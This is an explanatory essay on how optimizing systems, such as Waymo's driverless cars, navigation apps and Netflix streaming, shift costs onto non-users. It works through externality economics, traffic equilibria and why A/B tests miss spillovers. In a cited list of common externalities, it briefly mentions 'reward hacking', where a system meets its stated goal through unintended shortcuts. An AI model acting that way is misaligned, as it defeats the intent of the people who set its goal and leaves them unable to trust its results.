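# Harms to non-users: how developers can detect, measure and answer for costs that optimizing systems shift onto bystanders

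## What a harm to non-users is, and why developers miss it

A system harms non-users when it makes life worse for people who neither use it nor have agreed to its terms. Such harms often come from improvements. For example, a company may change its software and succeed in giving customers faster trips or cheaper deliveries, but leave other people worse off. Economists have studied such harms for more than a century, mostly on farms and in factories, and computer scientists have more recently applied the same ideas to software.

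In the summer of 2024, people living beside a San Francisco parking lot began waking to car horns. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, kept its cars there between rides, and the cars were honking at one another. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* dates the start to July 28 and counts at least two software updates that failed to end the noise. Waymo told Gizmodo that it had recently added a feature that makes a car honk when another vehicle reverses too close to it, to prevent low-speed collisions. The feature worked well on city streets, but the company "didn't quite anticipate" how often it would go off in its own lots. One resident, Randol White, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) that complaining was like "yelling into the void". White had ridden in Waymo cars several times, but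 the noise had nothing to do with his rides, and a neighbour who had never used the app would have heard the same horns.

That neighbour is a non-user, a person affected by a system who neither uses it nor has agreed to its terms. The lost sleep is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision or transaction that causes it. An objective function is the quantity that a system's builders want it to maximize or minimize, such as a driver's travel time or the number of collisions. An optimization update is a change that a developer makes to a system's objective, model, data or features to improve results for users or for itself. The honking feature was an optimization update meant to reduce collisions, and its objective did not include the neighbours' sleep.

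### A provider that means well

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) models this situation mathematically. The title stands for "protective optimization technologies", tools that affected people can use to push back against a system from outside, but the model is useful even without the tools.

Let θ be all the settings a provider can change. U(θ) is the value the provider gets from the system at those settings. B(θ) is the benefit, positive or negative, to all the people and surroundings the system affects. The provider cannot observe B directly, so it works from an estimate, B̂(θ).

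Kulynych and colleagues then assume an unusually generous provider. It looks for settings at which neither U nor B̂ can rise unless the other falls (economists call these Pareto-optimal), and from these it takes the setting with the highest B̂. Call that setting θ*. In effect the provider maximizes its estimate of the public benefit and consults its own gain only to break ties. Let θ° be the setting that the same procedure would have produced with the true B in place of the estimate. The externality is the difference between the two, judged by the true benefit:

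ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

ΔB is zero if the estimate is right and likely to be negative if it is wrong. Its size is the benefit lost because the provider worked from the wrong figures.

An invented example shows how this happens without any ill will. A grocery-delivery firm has to decide when its vans start loading. An earlier start means more morning deliveries. The firm surveys its customers carefully and would give up some profit to serve them better. The forty households beside the depot are not customers, and the firm does not survey them. All figures are in dollars a day.

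| Loading starts | Firm's profit (U) | Customers' benefit (the firm's estimate, B̂) | Neighbours' loss | True benefit (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. | 100 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 6 a.m. | 150 | 600 | 40 | 560 |
| 4 a.m. | 170 | 650 | 200 | 450 |

The firm has been loading at 7 a.m. It moves to 4 a.m., where both columns it can see are highest. If it had counted the neighbours, it would have chosen 6 a.m. So ΔB is 450 − 560, a loss of $110 a day.

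There are other reasonable measures of the damage besides that $110. The neighbours lose $200 a day, while the total benefit is only $50 lower than with the old 7 a.m. start. If the firm had chosen 6 a.m., ΔB would be zero even though forty households would still lose a combined $40 a day, because adding up benefits lets customers' gains cancel neighbours' losses. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge this weakness when they cite the economist Amartya Sen's criticism of maximizing welfare without regard to its distribution.

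They also find that, for a class of benefit functions with diminishing returns, the loss rises roughly with the square of a small error in the estimate, so doubling the error about quadruples the loss. This result covers only very small errors. Leaving a whole group of people out of the estimate is hardly a small error, so the formula can't be used to calculate the resulting loss.

### Why the estimate leaves people out

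The same research group listed the externalities it considers common in optimizing systems. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, name seven:

- disregard for non-users and for the surroundings in which a system operates;
- disregard for some users in favour of "high-value" ones;
- experiments whose risks fall on users and surroundings while the provider gets the benefit;
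- poor performance when a system built on data from one setting goes to work in another;
- errors that fall mostly on minorities, because favouring the most common case raises overall accuracy;
- shortcuts by which a system meets its stated goal through unintended actions, often called "reward hacking";
- mass data collection, which concentrates power in the few organisations that hold the data.

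Only the first item is about non-users by definition, but several of the others affect them too. A company that tests a self-driving car on public roads exposes pedestrians to the risks of the experiment. The Waymo horns seem to be an example of the fourth item, since a feature that suited the streets caused problems in a parking lot.

The simplest reason developers miss such harms is that they lack data about them. A provider learns about the people who use its app from the clicks, trips and complaints they generate along the way. Overdorf and colleagues point out that Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, had no explicit way to get feedback from non-users affected by its routing. More data of the usual kind would not have helped, since all of it came from drivers using the app.

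Other providers have the information, or could easily get it, but have no reason to act on it. Overdorf and colleagues object to treating every harm as a design accident. A company may profit from harming others, in which case it won't use better tools for detecting the harm. Kulynych and colleagues expect the externality to be larger in these cases than when the provider is unaware of it. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it.

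Other effects hardly exist until many people use the system. A steady stream of drivers changes a side street, though one driver would bother nobody. Overdorf and colleagues note that such an effect may become evident only after deployment, especially where several routing apps operate at once. Kulynych and colleagues add that even a company that knew every resident's needs could probably not control how its routes interact with those of its competitors. The honking also depended on the number of cars. A horn that warns one reversing car is useful, and it would probably have passed a test with a handful of cars on ordinary streets. The trouble started where dozens of cars were manoeuvring around each other all night.

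*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) sorts the causes differently, into ignorance, error and a preference for short-term interests. Its "ignorance" covers both missing data and unforeseen interactions. It seems better to separate these, because a developer can fill in missing data by asking people before release, but an effect of mass use may require a staged release and observation afterwards.

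Nokhiz and colleagues' main example is an office that assigns employees time slots at the water cooler. The original objective is to minimize waiting, with one slot per employee and a limit on how many employees can share a slot. The schedule cuts waiting but also breaks up the conversations through which colleagues build trust and exchange ideas. Nokhiz and colleagues class the employees as external stakeholders, even though they work there, because the objective left out their goals and they had no influence over it. To fix this, they propose adding a term for every pair of employees that rewards a schedule if the two share a slot and penalizes it if they do not.

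This illustrates what economists call internalizing an externality, which means including an outside cost in the calculations of whoever causes it. One difficulty is that the company needs a value for every pair of employees, which is the knowledge it lacked in the first place. Another is that Nokhiz and colleagues propose counting benefits to the company, such as new ideas, so employees' enjoyment of being around each other counts only if it raises output. A developer could make the same mistake with non-users by counting their complaints only as a risk to its reputation.

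### Pigou's charge and Coase's reply

The classic remedy for an externality is to charge the cost to whoever causes it. In *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), Arthur Pigou described cases where a person who sells a service to a customer also injures other people, who cannot enforce compensation. His examples include rabbits from a game preserve that overrun neighboring land, and factory smoke that made townspeople spend more on laundry and artificial light. The seller and customer cannot correct this by changing their contract, because the injured people are not party to it, but the state can correct it with a tax.

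Suppose the city charges the delivery firm a tax equal to the neighbours' loss. The firm then makes $100 at 7 a.m. and $110 at 6 a.m., but loses $30 at 4 a.m. Even an owner who cares only about profit will now choose 6 a.m. But someone has to measure the neighbours' loss before the city can set the tax. The money also goes to the city, so the households are still $40 a day worse off unless the city passes it on. The blog Conversable Economist (2017) remarks that Pigou's own chapter gives arguments to those who doubt that governments can apply such taxes well.

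Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, rejected the way Pigou's followers framed harm. He argued that harm is reciprocal: protecting a factory's neighbour harms the factory, so the question is which harm to allow. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer destroys $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 for its removal, which the rancher gives up by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps the same number of cattle under both rules, and the law affects only which of the two men ends up richer.

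The argument holds only if rights are clear, since nobody can buy or sell a right until it is settled in law who holds it. Bargaining must also cost nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. At the depot, a return from 4 a.m. to 6 a.m. is worth $160 a day to the neighbours and costs the firm and its customers $70, so both sides could gain from a deal. Split among forty households, however, the gain is $4 a day each, and a household that pays nothing gets the same quiet as one that pays, so most will wait for someone else to organise. People affected by software often have to work out first that a particular system is the cause, which is hard when, for example, a car on a residential street carries no sign of which app sent it there.

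Coase drew a similar conclusion about smoke. He thought government regulation was particularly likely to do better than the market when a nuisance affects many people. But he also believed that economists overrated regulation in general, and he counted doing nothing among the options.

His evidence came partly from English nuisance cases. One of the best known is *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), which arose from a London confectioner's heavy machinery (Essential Scholars, 2023). A similar dispute is under way in Santa Monica, California, where Waymo began charging its cars at two lots in November 2024. Hall (2026) reports in *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica* that residents complained of beeping, humming, flashing lights and traffic. Waymo changed its software to soften the reversing beeps and put up barriers against light and sound. The city council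 still ordered the lots to stop operating between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., Waymo sued, and the city countersued. Waymo argued that its permits allowed charging around the clock, while the city relied on nuisance law.

In July 2026 a judge granted the city a preliminary injunction, finding that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, which could charge its cars by day. This is the comparison that Coase recommended. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) reports that by mid-September a California court had overturned the injunction and allowed overnight work to resume until trial. Before the July ruling, the two sides had gone through what city officials described as "an extensive mediation process" (Casuso, 2026, *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations*). So bargaining failed even though the city had taken on the cost of organising the residents. Both sides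 claimed the right to decide what happened at night, so neither had much reason to pay the other for it.

### Losses through prices, and benefits to outsiders

Some losses to outsiders do not reduce total welfare. When a better method lowers a price, the old producers lose what the buyers gain. Pigou therefore saw a fallacy in the argument that new railways should compensate the owners of existing canals. Economists call such effects pecuniary externalities. They distinguish them from real costs such as noise or smoke, which leave one person worse off without transferring money to anyone else.

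Pecuniary and real harms are easy to confuse in practice. Kulynych and colleagues cite Airbnb, the short-term rental site, for disrupting neighbourhoods by changing rents and the mix of residents. The higher rent is a pecuniary harm, because the tenant's loss is the landlord's income, while the loss of a settled neighbourhood is a real one. A single net total hides the tenant's loss because the landlord's gain cancels it out, so price effects are best recorded separately, with a note of who gained and who lost.

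Externalities can also be benefits. Pigou mentions lamps at the doors of private houses, which light the street for everyone, and scientific research, whose discoveries spread far beyond those who paid for them. White, the San Francisco resident kept awake by the horns, also commuted by bicycle and found Waymo's cars much safer to ride beside than human drivers, a benefit any cyclist would share. A provider that leaves such benefits out of B̂ will tend to build too little of what produces them, and ΔB is negative here too.

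Any case of harm to non-users therefore raises three issues. The first is whether the developer could have detected the harm, before release or soon after, with information it had or could have obtained. The second is how large the harm is, which depends on the baseline, the estimate of what would have happened without the update. For the delivery depot, $200, $110 and $50 a day are all correct answers to slightly different questions. The third is what redress an affected person can obtain, such as correction or compensation, and who has to provide it. White had contacted Waymo about the horns but had not heard back when the Los Angeles Times spoke to him.

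## Navigation apps and traffic on residential streets

Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze show each driver the fastest route to a destination. When the highway is jammed, that route often runs past people's houses. Engineers call the result cut-through traffic. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) defines it as traffic that passes through a residential neighbourhood without starting or ending there.

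In January 2015 the Los Angeles Times' *New traffic apps may be pushing cars into residential areas* described a hilly street in Sherman Oaks, Los Angeles, where more than 150 cars came through in under an hour one Monday morning and the queue at the traffic light blocked more than a dozen driveways. Residents blamed the apps. A Waze spokeswoman said that the app sends people along a variety of routes to "avoid generating congestion of our own", and that the company had seen no data suggesting unusually heavy use of any one residential street. The city's transport department, which received hundreds of traffic complaints a year, had no way to tie an increase in traffic to a single cause.

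### How the fastest route fills a side street

An invented example shows how traffic ends up on residential streets. Every hour, 4,000 drivers need to get past a town. They can take a highway around it or a street through it, and both routes slow down as they fill. The trip takes 10 + x/200 minutes when x cars an hour use the highway, and 15 + y/100 minutes when y cars an hour use the town street.

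Before the app, all drivers follow the road signs and stay on the highway, so the trip takes 30 minutes. The town street is empty and would take 15, so the first driver to install the app saves 15 minutes. Once 500 drivers an hour cut through town, the highway takes 27.5 minutes and the street takes 20, so switching saves only 7.5. At 1,000 drivers an hour, both routes take 25 minutes and switching saves no time. If 1,200 drivers an hour took the street, their trip would take 27 minutes, compared with 24 on the highway, and the app would start sending drivers back to the highway.

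This resting point is a Wardrop equilibrium, after the British transport researcher John Wardrop. Every route in use takes the same time, and no driver could arrive sooner by switching. To find it, set the two travel times equal:

10 + (4,000 − y)/200 = 15 + y/100, which gives y = 1,000.

*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues, 2017) models the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles and two parallel streets. In its model, travel times became equal when only about 17% of drivers used a routing app.

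Drivers without the app are non-users too, and in the example they gain, because their highway trip drops from 30 minutes to 25 when other drivers leave the highway. The residents get 1,000 cars an hour on a street that had no through traffic before. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, Cabannes's 2022 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that American planners design a local city street for fewer than 700 vehicles a day. Cabannes explains that the apps take into account how many cars a road can carry in an hour, but not how many planners meant it to carry in a day. A quiet street can carry far more cars than its residents or its surface can comfortably take, and routing algorithms treat the difference as spare capacity.

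Real traffic may never settle at the equilibrium. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, modelled drivers whose apps can change their route at every junction. With two parallel highways, congestion could swing back and forth between them indefinitely, as drivers switched to whichever was faster. They suggest that apps could prevent this by updating their advice less often. In Cabannes's simulation of the I-210, the app's predictions became less reliable once more than about 30% of drivers followed them, because the simulated app did not account for the other cars it was sending the same way. Swings like these would bring people living on the side street bursts of traffic instead of a steady stream.

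### The best number of cars for drivers and for residents

Equal travel times are not necessarily the best result even for drivers. If y cars an hour go through town, the total time that all 4,000 drivers spend on the road, in minutes, is:

T(y) = (4,000 − y)(30 − y/200) + y(15 + y/100) = 120,000 − 35y + 3y²/200

Total travel time is lowest when about 1,167 cars take the street, so selfish routing sends too few cars through town. This happens because drivers ignore the delay they cause to others. At the equilibrium, an extra car on the highway delays 3,000 others by 1/200 of a minute each, a total of 15 minutes. An extra car on the street delays 1,000 others by 1/100 of a minute each, a total of 10 minutes. Moving one driver from the highway to the street would therefore save everyone else a combined 5 minutes. But drivers wouldn't choose to switch, because with 1,167 cars on the street,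 that route takes almost 27 minutes and the highway takes 24.

In this case, coordinating drivers for the common good would send another 167 cars an hour past the houses. Researchers often recommend such coordination and criticize apps for routing each driver selfishly.

Now suppose that each car through town harms the residents as much as r minutes of delay would harm a driver. Adding this cost, r × y, to the total changes the best number of cars to:

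y = (35 − r) × 100/3

If r is 5, the best number is 1,000, which selfish routing happens to produce. If r is 20, the best number is 500. If r is 35 or more, no through traffic should use the street. The table shows the totals for r = 20, in minutes per hour of traffic.

| Cars through town | Total driving time | Cost to residents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no app) | 120,000 | 0 | 120,000 |
| 500 (best overall) | 106,250 | 10,000 | 116,250 |
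| 1,000 (selfish routing) | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| 1,167 (best for drivers) | 99,600 | 23,300 | 122,900 |

At this value of r, the ordinary app produces no net benefit because residents lose exactly as much as drivers gain. The app that is most efficient for drivers is worse overall than no app. A developer who measured only travel time would rank the options in almost the reverse order.

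The totals also don't show who bears the harm. With selfish routing, each of the 4,000 drivers saves 5 minutes, while all 20,000 minutes of harm fall on the households on one street.

### Measurements on the I-210 and in Fremont

Several large streets run parallel to the I-210 freeway east from Pasadena. Cabannes compared the freeway with four alternatives that Google Maps routinely suggested in 2017. On March 10, 2014, the freeway was the fastest route until it slowed between 3:30 and 4 p.m. From 4 to 5 p.m., all five routes took almost the same time, as Wardrop's principle predicts when enough drivers have live traffic information.

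Cabannes then compared average rush-hour times for the first half of 2014 with those for the first half of 2015. The parallel routes had slowed by roughly 20%, or about five minutes. The freeway still took about 15 minutes and remained the fastest route on average, so the equal times of March 10 seem typical only of bad afternoons. He suggests that the freeway got no faster because either new drivers took the space that others had left, or too few cars had left to make a difference on a road where each lane carries about 2,000 vehicles an hour. In both cases, the people who stayed on the freeway did not get the time savings shown in the worked example.

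During March rush hours, typical traffic flow through the Baldwin Avenue off-ramp in Arcadia tripled between 2014 and 2017. At the nearby Michillinda Avenue off-ramp, it rose by half between 2013 and 2017. Navigation apps commonly recommended both exits. Cabannes considers it unlikely that growth in Arcadia alone explains the increase, and attributes part of it to the apps.

He can't say how large a part, because the state counts cars with wire loops in the road surface that only register each passing vehicle. A car leaving at Baldwin Avenue might belong to an Arcadia resident going home, a shopper, or a commuter who will rejoin the freeway a few exits later, and the loop records all three identically. It also can't register whether the driver was following an app, a road sign or a habit. The ramp counts don't show which cars continue onto residential streets, and the four parallel routes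 are mainly larger roads. The I-210 data are therefore good evidence that drivers spread out from the freeway, but only indirect evidence about traffic on residential streets.

To observe cut-through traffic directly, an investigator needs the paths of individual vehicles, from number-plate cameras, drones or phones. Cabannes reports one such study in Fremont, a city between Silicon Valley and the commuter towns to its north-east, where side streets could be ten minutes faster than the freeway during rush hour. The study used recorded trips from a sample of vehicles and found that 10% of the traffic that would normally take the I-680 freeway was using two city roads instead on afternoons in 2019. The loop detector at the relevant exit had recorded only 14% of the traffic over the previous five years, so it would have been little help. A small share of a freeway's traffic can be most of the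 traffic on a street. In nearby Pleasanton, a similar study found that 84% of the cars on Laurel Creek Drive were cutting through in 2016.

But even complete paths would not show why drivers took them. Between 2014 and 2018, Silicon Valley gained 152,000 jobs and only 28,000 homes, and 86,000 of the new workers lived north or east of Fremont. Many of them would have looked for a way around the jam even without an app. The baseline for Fremont is the traffic its streets would have carried in 2019 with the same job growth but no apps, which nobody has measured or can now observe.

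Official statistics show that traffic on Britain's minor roads grew by 26% between 2010 and 2019, compared with 12% on major roads. Metz (2022), in *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, argues that navigation apps are the most likely main cause. He rules out delivery vans, because vans of all kinds made up only 15% of traffic on urban minor roads, and traffic-calming schemes, which should have reduced traffic. Growth also varied widely between places, which is consistent with drivers avoiding particular jams.

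The 26% figure is itself uncertain. The government normally counts cars at a fixed sample of places on minor roads, and that sample had shown growth of only 6%. The government got the higher figure after a recount at 10,000 locations. In London, the revision changed a 1.8% fall in total traffic since 2009 to a 17.9% rise, and the government began a review of its methods. If the old sample missed most of the growth, it is hard to be confident about when or where it happened, let alone why.

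The companies are in a much better position because their apps record where phones go. Google or Waze could count how many of its users it sends down a given street and how many would have gone there anyway. Cabannes knew of no city traffic department in the United States or Europe with comparable data. He suggests that cities ask the companies for it, but acknowledges that location records raise privacy problems. Hourly totals for each street would reveal much less about individuals than full trip records, and would have been enough to check Waze's claim about Sherman Oaks.

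### Scenic, safe and simple routes

Routing apps can optimize for more than travel time. By 2016, Waze offered drivers in Rio de Janeiro routes that avoided areas with high violent crime, and researchers had designed routes that favour beautiful surroundings. In *Beautiful…but at What Cost?* (2017), Johnson, Henderson and colleagues tested how such routing would affect the places people drive through.

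They built their own routing program and generated about 5,000 random trips in each of four cities: San Francisco, New York, London and Manila. For each trip, they compared the fastest route with alternatives:

- The scenic route was the most beautiful of up to 1,000 fast routes, judging by the words people had attached to photos and tweets from each place.
- The safe route avoided the tenth of census tracts with the most crime for their size, except on highways. They tested this only in San Francisco and New York, which publish the necessary crime data.
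- The simple route had the easiest intersections.

Scenic routing moved cars from highways to roads around parks and slower neighbourhood roads. Cars on scenic routes spent 25–50% more of their time on such roads than cars on the other routes. In San Francisco, scenic routing cut the share of time spent on highways by about 70%. Simple routing favoured highways, which have few intersections.

In San Francisco, safe routing moved traffic out of poorer districts such as the Tenderloin. Typical household incomes were about $15,000 higher where traffic increased than where it decreased. In New York, traffic shifted towards somewhat poorer areas instead, so a developer who tested safe routing in only one of these cities would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Less traffic can also do harm, since shops may lose customers when drivers avoid their street.

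Johnson and colleagues also requested routes from Google Maps and MapQuest, and found no major externalities in either when compared with the fastest route. Google's routes therefore affected neighbourhoods about as much as ordinary fastest-route directions would, and those directions are what the residents of Sherman Oaks were complaining about. The audit left out Waze, which offered no public way to request routes in bulk. It also covered only the directions given at the start of a trip, so it would have missed any shortcut that an app suggested once the driver was stuck in traffic.

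The study is mainly valuable for its method, which required no access to any company's systems and no drivers on real roads. A company considering a new routing objective could run the same comparison before release to see which streets would gain traffic.

### Why simulated Italian cities show the opposite

In simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) found that wider use of navigation apps concentrated traffic on fewer roads. If apps push cars onto small streets, wider use should instead spread traffic over more roads. For their paper, *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, they took real trips from vehicles' GPS records and requested routes for them from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They then simulated the morning rush hour with between none and all of the drivers following the advice, repeating each simulation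 ten times.

When few drivers used navigation apps, traffic covered slightly more of the road network than before. When all drivers did, it covered up to 14% fewer road segments in Florence and Rome, and up to 7% fewer in Milan. Traffic moved onto highways and major arterial roads, which make up about 6% of the network. Their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome. Emissions per car fell by about a fifth when every driver in Milan used Google Maps or TomTom, but Bing Maps raised them by 9% in Rome.

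Much of the contrast with Los Angeles probably comes from different assumptions about drivers without an app. Cabannes assumes that they follow the signs and stay on the freeway, so an app can only lead them off it. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that they try to find the fastest route but make mistakes. Their simulation multiplies the expected time on each road by a random factor between 1 and 5, which scatters these drivers over many small streets. Using an app then moves them onto the main roads.

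The worked example can show both effects. Suppose that, before the app, 2,000 of the 4,000 drivers had been driving through town by mistake, so that the street took 35 minutes and the highway 20. The app would still have brought traffic on the street to the same equilibrium of 1,000 cars, but for the residents that would have been half the previous traffic.

The researchers also requested directions for future dates, so that accidents and roadworks on the day would not distort the results. The services therefore based their routes on typical traffic and could not react to jams that formed within the simulation. Drivers turned off the I-210 during such jams. The I-210 is also a single busy corridor with obvious parallel routes, while the Italian figures cover whole cities. Total traffic on a city's small streets can fall even when traffic on a few of them triples.

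In an example from Cabannes, whether drivers themselves gain from an app also depends on the baseline, here the routes they knew before. In his network, 100 drivers travel from A to D through B, through C, or through both using a short link from B to C. The roads A–B and C–D slow down with traffic, taking 1 + x/100 units of time for x cars. A–C and B–D always take 2 units, and the link takes 0.25. If everyone has an app, the trip takes 3.75 units. If drivers had previously known only the route over the link, they would all have taken it and needed 4.25 units, so the app helps everyone. If they had not known about the link, they would have split evenly between the other two routes and needed 3.5 units, so the app makes everyone slower. The second case is an example of Braess's paradox, in which an additional road makes every trip longer.

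Cornacchia and colleagues point out that people also live beside main roads, often on the outskirts of the city, and would get more noise and pollution from added traffic. They think this could widen existing social disparities. Whether added traffic does more harm there than on a quiet street depends on how many people live along each road and how much an additional car bothers them.

### The defence that apps spread congestion they did not create

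Waze made a serious argument in its 2015 reply that jobs, housing and a shortage of road space put the cars on the road, not the apps. It also argued that a driver who leaves a jam makes it shorter for everyone behind. Even the Italian simulations partly support Waze's case, since moderate use of apps reduced emissions in all three cities.

In Google's own study, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated a December day in 2020 in Salt Lake City, with roughly 80,000 to 140,000 trips an hour. In the baseline, cars followed routes that phone owners had actually taken. In the comparison, the researchers gave randomly selected cars the fastest route at departure. The number of cars selected matched the number of real requests for Google's directions. The selected drivers saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their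 carbon dioxide emissions. Those whose route changed saved 12.5% and 3.4%.

At rush hour, the simulation's trip times differed from real ones by about 25%, and its traffic counts by about 35%. These errors partly cancel when one simulated day is compared with another, so the savings may still be about right. The researchers expected larger savings once traffic recovered from the pandemic. They also noted that some baseline drivers were probably already using navigation, which would make the measured benefit too small.

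The paper leaves out information needed to judge the harm to non-users. The simulation contained every car on every road, but Arora and colleagues report savings only for the drivers who received new routes. They do not say whether the other drivers became faster or slower, or how much traffic moved onto residential streets. The same simulation could have produced both figures with little extra work. Google has since tested its routing on real roads, in a ten-city experiment published in 2026.

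The defence has two other weaknesses. First, residents object precisely to the spreading of congestion. They did not create the jam either, and it reached them only because the app showed drivers the route. Second, relieving a busy road tends to attract new traffic. Metz describes how the prospect of delay keeps some people from driving, so any new capacity fills with trips they had been putting off. If apps turn side streets into extra capacity, they probably do create some of the traffic they spread. This would also explain why the I-210 got no faster.

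### Noise, crashes and road wear

The worked example needed a value for r, the harm that one more car does to the people living on the street. There seems to be no good estimate of r for any real street, so towns that have closed streets to through traffic had to decide without one.

The widest survey of these harms, *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024), relies on news articles because the researchers found no dataset that would allow a systematic analysis. They screened 3,052 articles and identified 90 separate stories about problems caused by navigation apps. Congestion appeared in 34, heavy lorries on unsuitable roads in 21, law-breaking by drivers in 16, damage to roads and property in 11, accidents in 9 and pollution in 8. In 69 articles that Cabannes collected separately, safety was the most common concern (39), followed by congestion (23). These counts are useful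 for deciding what to measure, but they can't show how common each problem is, because a lorry stuck on a railway crossing is more likely to make the news than a slight increase in noise in someone's bedroom.

Police records make crashes easier to count than other harms, but crashes are rare on any one residential street. *Analyzing Residential Speeding Using Connected Vehicle Data* (2026) reports no recorded crashes on 4,645 residential road segments around Charlottesville, Virginia, and only one or two on most of the others. A street could become twice as dangerous and still go years without a crash. Speeds recorded by cars would reveal the danger sooner. Another option is to multiply the distance that diverted cars drive by the average risk on minor roads, though this again requires knowing how many cars the apps diverted. In Britain, pedestrians are 17% more likely to be killed or seriously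 injured for each mile driven on a minor road than on a major one, according to a Guardian article that Schade and colleagues quote.

Air pollution varies too much from place to place for a few monitors to capture. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) notes that pollution from a road usually fades to normal levels within a few hundred metres, and that even the two sides of one street can differ. Switzerland's national monitoring network has 16 stations. The paper instead models pollution in six villages in the Swiss Alps, where navigation systems send holiday and freight traffic when queues form at the Gotthard road tunnel. The model traces exhaust from each simulated car through the air to the homes of a simulated population. It runs on a single laptop and its code is public, so expense is no longer a strong reason to skip this step. Its results are still estimates,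 and it omits some physical detail to reduce the computing power it needs.

Noise is at a similar stage. Traffic simulators can already calculate how much noise cars make. Cornacchia and colleagues calculated it and found that it tracked carbon dioxide emissions so closely that they reported only the emissions. But the harm from noise, unlike the harm from carbon dioxide, depends heavily on where and when a car makes it, such as whether the car passes a warehouse at noon or a bedroom at six in the morning. Total noise is therefore a poor measure of r without a map of who can hear it and when.

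Road wear has a more definite price, because someone eventually has to repair the surface. It grows with the number and weight of vehicles. In the United States, most of the money that drivers pay in fuel taxes and tolls goes to the states, which maintain the highways, while cities maintain local streets. When an app moves commuters from highways to local streets, the city has to pay for more repairs, though the state still collects most of the money. Cabannes argues that states should subsidize the upkeep of local roads that commuters use. To calculate the subsidy, a state would have to know how many of the cars on those roads were only passing through.

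## Google's ten-city routing experiment

Arora and colleagues estimated the benefits of Google Maps by simulating traffic in Salt Lake City, so their estimate depends on how realistic the simulation is. A test on real roads avoids that problem, but the software industry's usual method, the A/B test, gives misleading answers about traffic. In an A/B test, a company gives an update to a random group of users, keeps the old version for everyone else and compares the two groups. This works well when one user's version doesn't affect other people, as with the colour of a button. On a busy road, every car affects the cars behind it, so the update can also change the travel times of drivers who still have the old version.

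### Why an A/B test misreads traffic

In the invented town from the previous section, all 4,000 drivers an hour took the highway before the app existed, and the trip took 30 minutes. Suppose the company tests its shortcut through town on 500 of them. Those drivers take 20 minutes and the rest take 27.5, so the test shows a gain of 7.5 minutes. After a full release, everyone takes 25 minutes, which is 5 minutes less than before the app.

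| Drivers given the shortcut | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip (minutes) | Gain shown by the test (minutes) | Cars past the houses per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 1 |
| 500 | 20 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 (full release) | 25 | – | – | 1,000 |

The result depends on the size of the test group. With a test group of 1,000 drivers, the update looks useless, although all 4,000 drivers arrive five minutes sooner than before.

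The cause is interference, which occurs when treating some people in an experiment changes outcomes for others. When 500 cars leave the highway, the drivers who stay on it speed up too, so their trips are no longer a valid baseline for driving without the update. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) separates two quantities that an A/B test mixes up. The total treatment effect compares everyone having the update with nobody having it, which here is 25 − 30, or five minutes saved. The spillover is the change for people who did not get the update, which in the 500-driver test is 27.5 − 30, or 2.5 minutes saved.

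The residents are in neither the treatment group nor the control group. During the 500-driver test their street already carries half the traffic it will eventually get, and the company has no figure for this. Surveying residents wouldn't let the A/B test measure harm to them, because every household on the street hears the same cars, which leaves no untreated households there to compare with.

Spang and colleagues found the same problem at Netflix. In 2020, Netflix limited the data rate of its videos to relieve networks overloaded during the pandemic. This cut its traffic by 25% in many countries and reduced congestion. But in an A/B test, the limited streams received data 5% more slowly than the others, as if the limit had made things worse.

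To find out why, the researchers used two very similar links between Netflix and an internet provider, both of which were congested every evening. For five days they limited 95% of the streams on one link and 5% on the other. Comparing the links showed that the limit raised average data speeds by 12%. Speeds rose by 16% for the few streams left unlimited on the first link. Neither gain had appeared in the A/B test because limited and unlimited streams shared the same queue.

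In this case the people outside the treatment group benefited, but interference can also hide harm to them. In a laboratory test, Spang and colleagues had ten applications share a link, with some opening two connections and the others one. Applications with two connections were always twice as fast as those with one. When all ten opened two, none was faster than before, and the share of data that had to be resent tripled. When nine opened two, the tenth lost a quarter of its speed. A company relying on an A/B test would have released an update that sped up some people's applications only by slowing down other people's.

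### Turning an update on and off for a whole city

Only two of Netflix's thousands of links were suitable for this comparison, and no two cities have the same roads and commuters. A switchback experiment instead compares a city with itself by turning an update on and off for the whole area in alternating periods. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) traces the method to early agricultural experiments.

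Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company with a new way of setting fares. If only some drivers get the new fares, they may change their behaviour and so affect the drivers on the old ones. The company therefore flips a coin, possibly a weighted one, at set times to decide which version the whole city gets.

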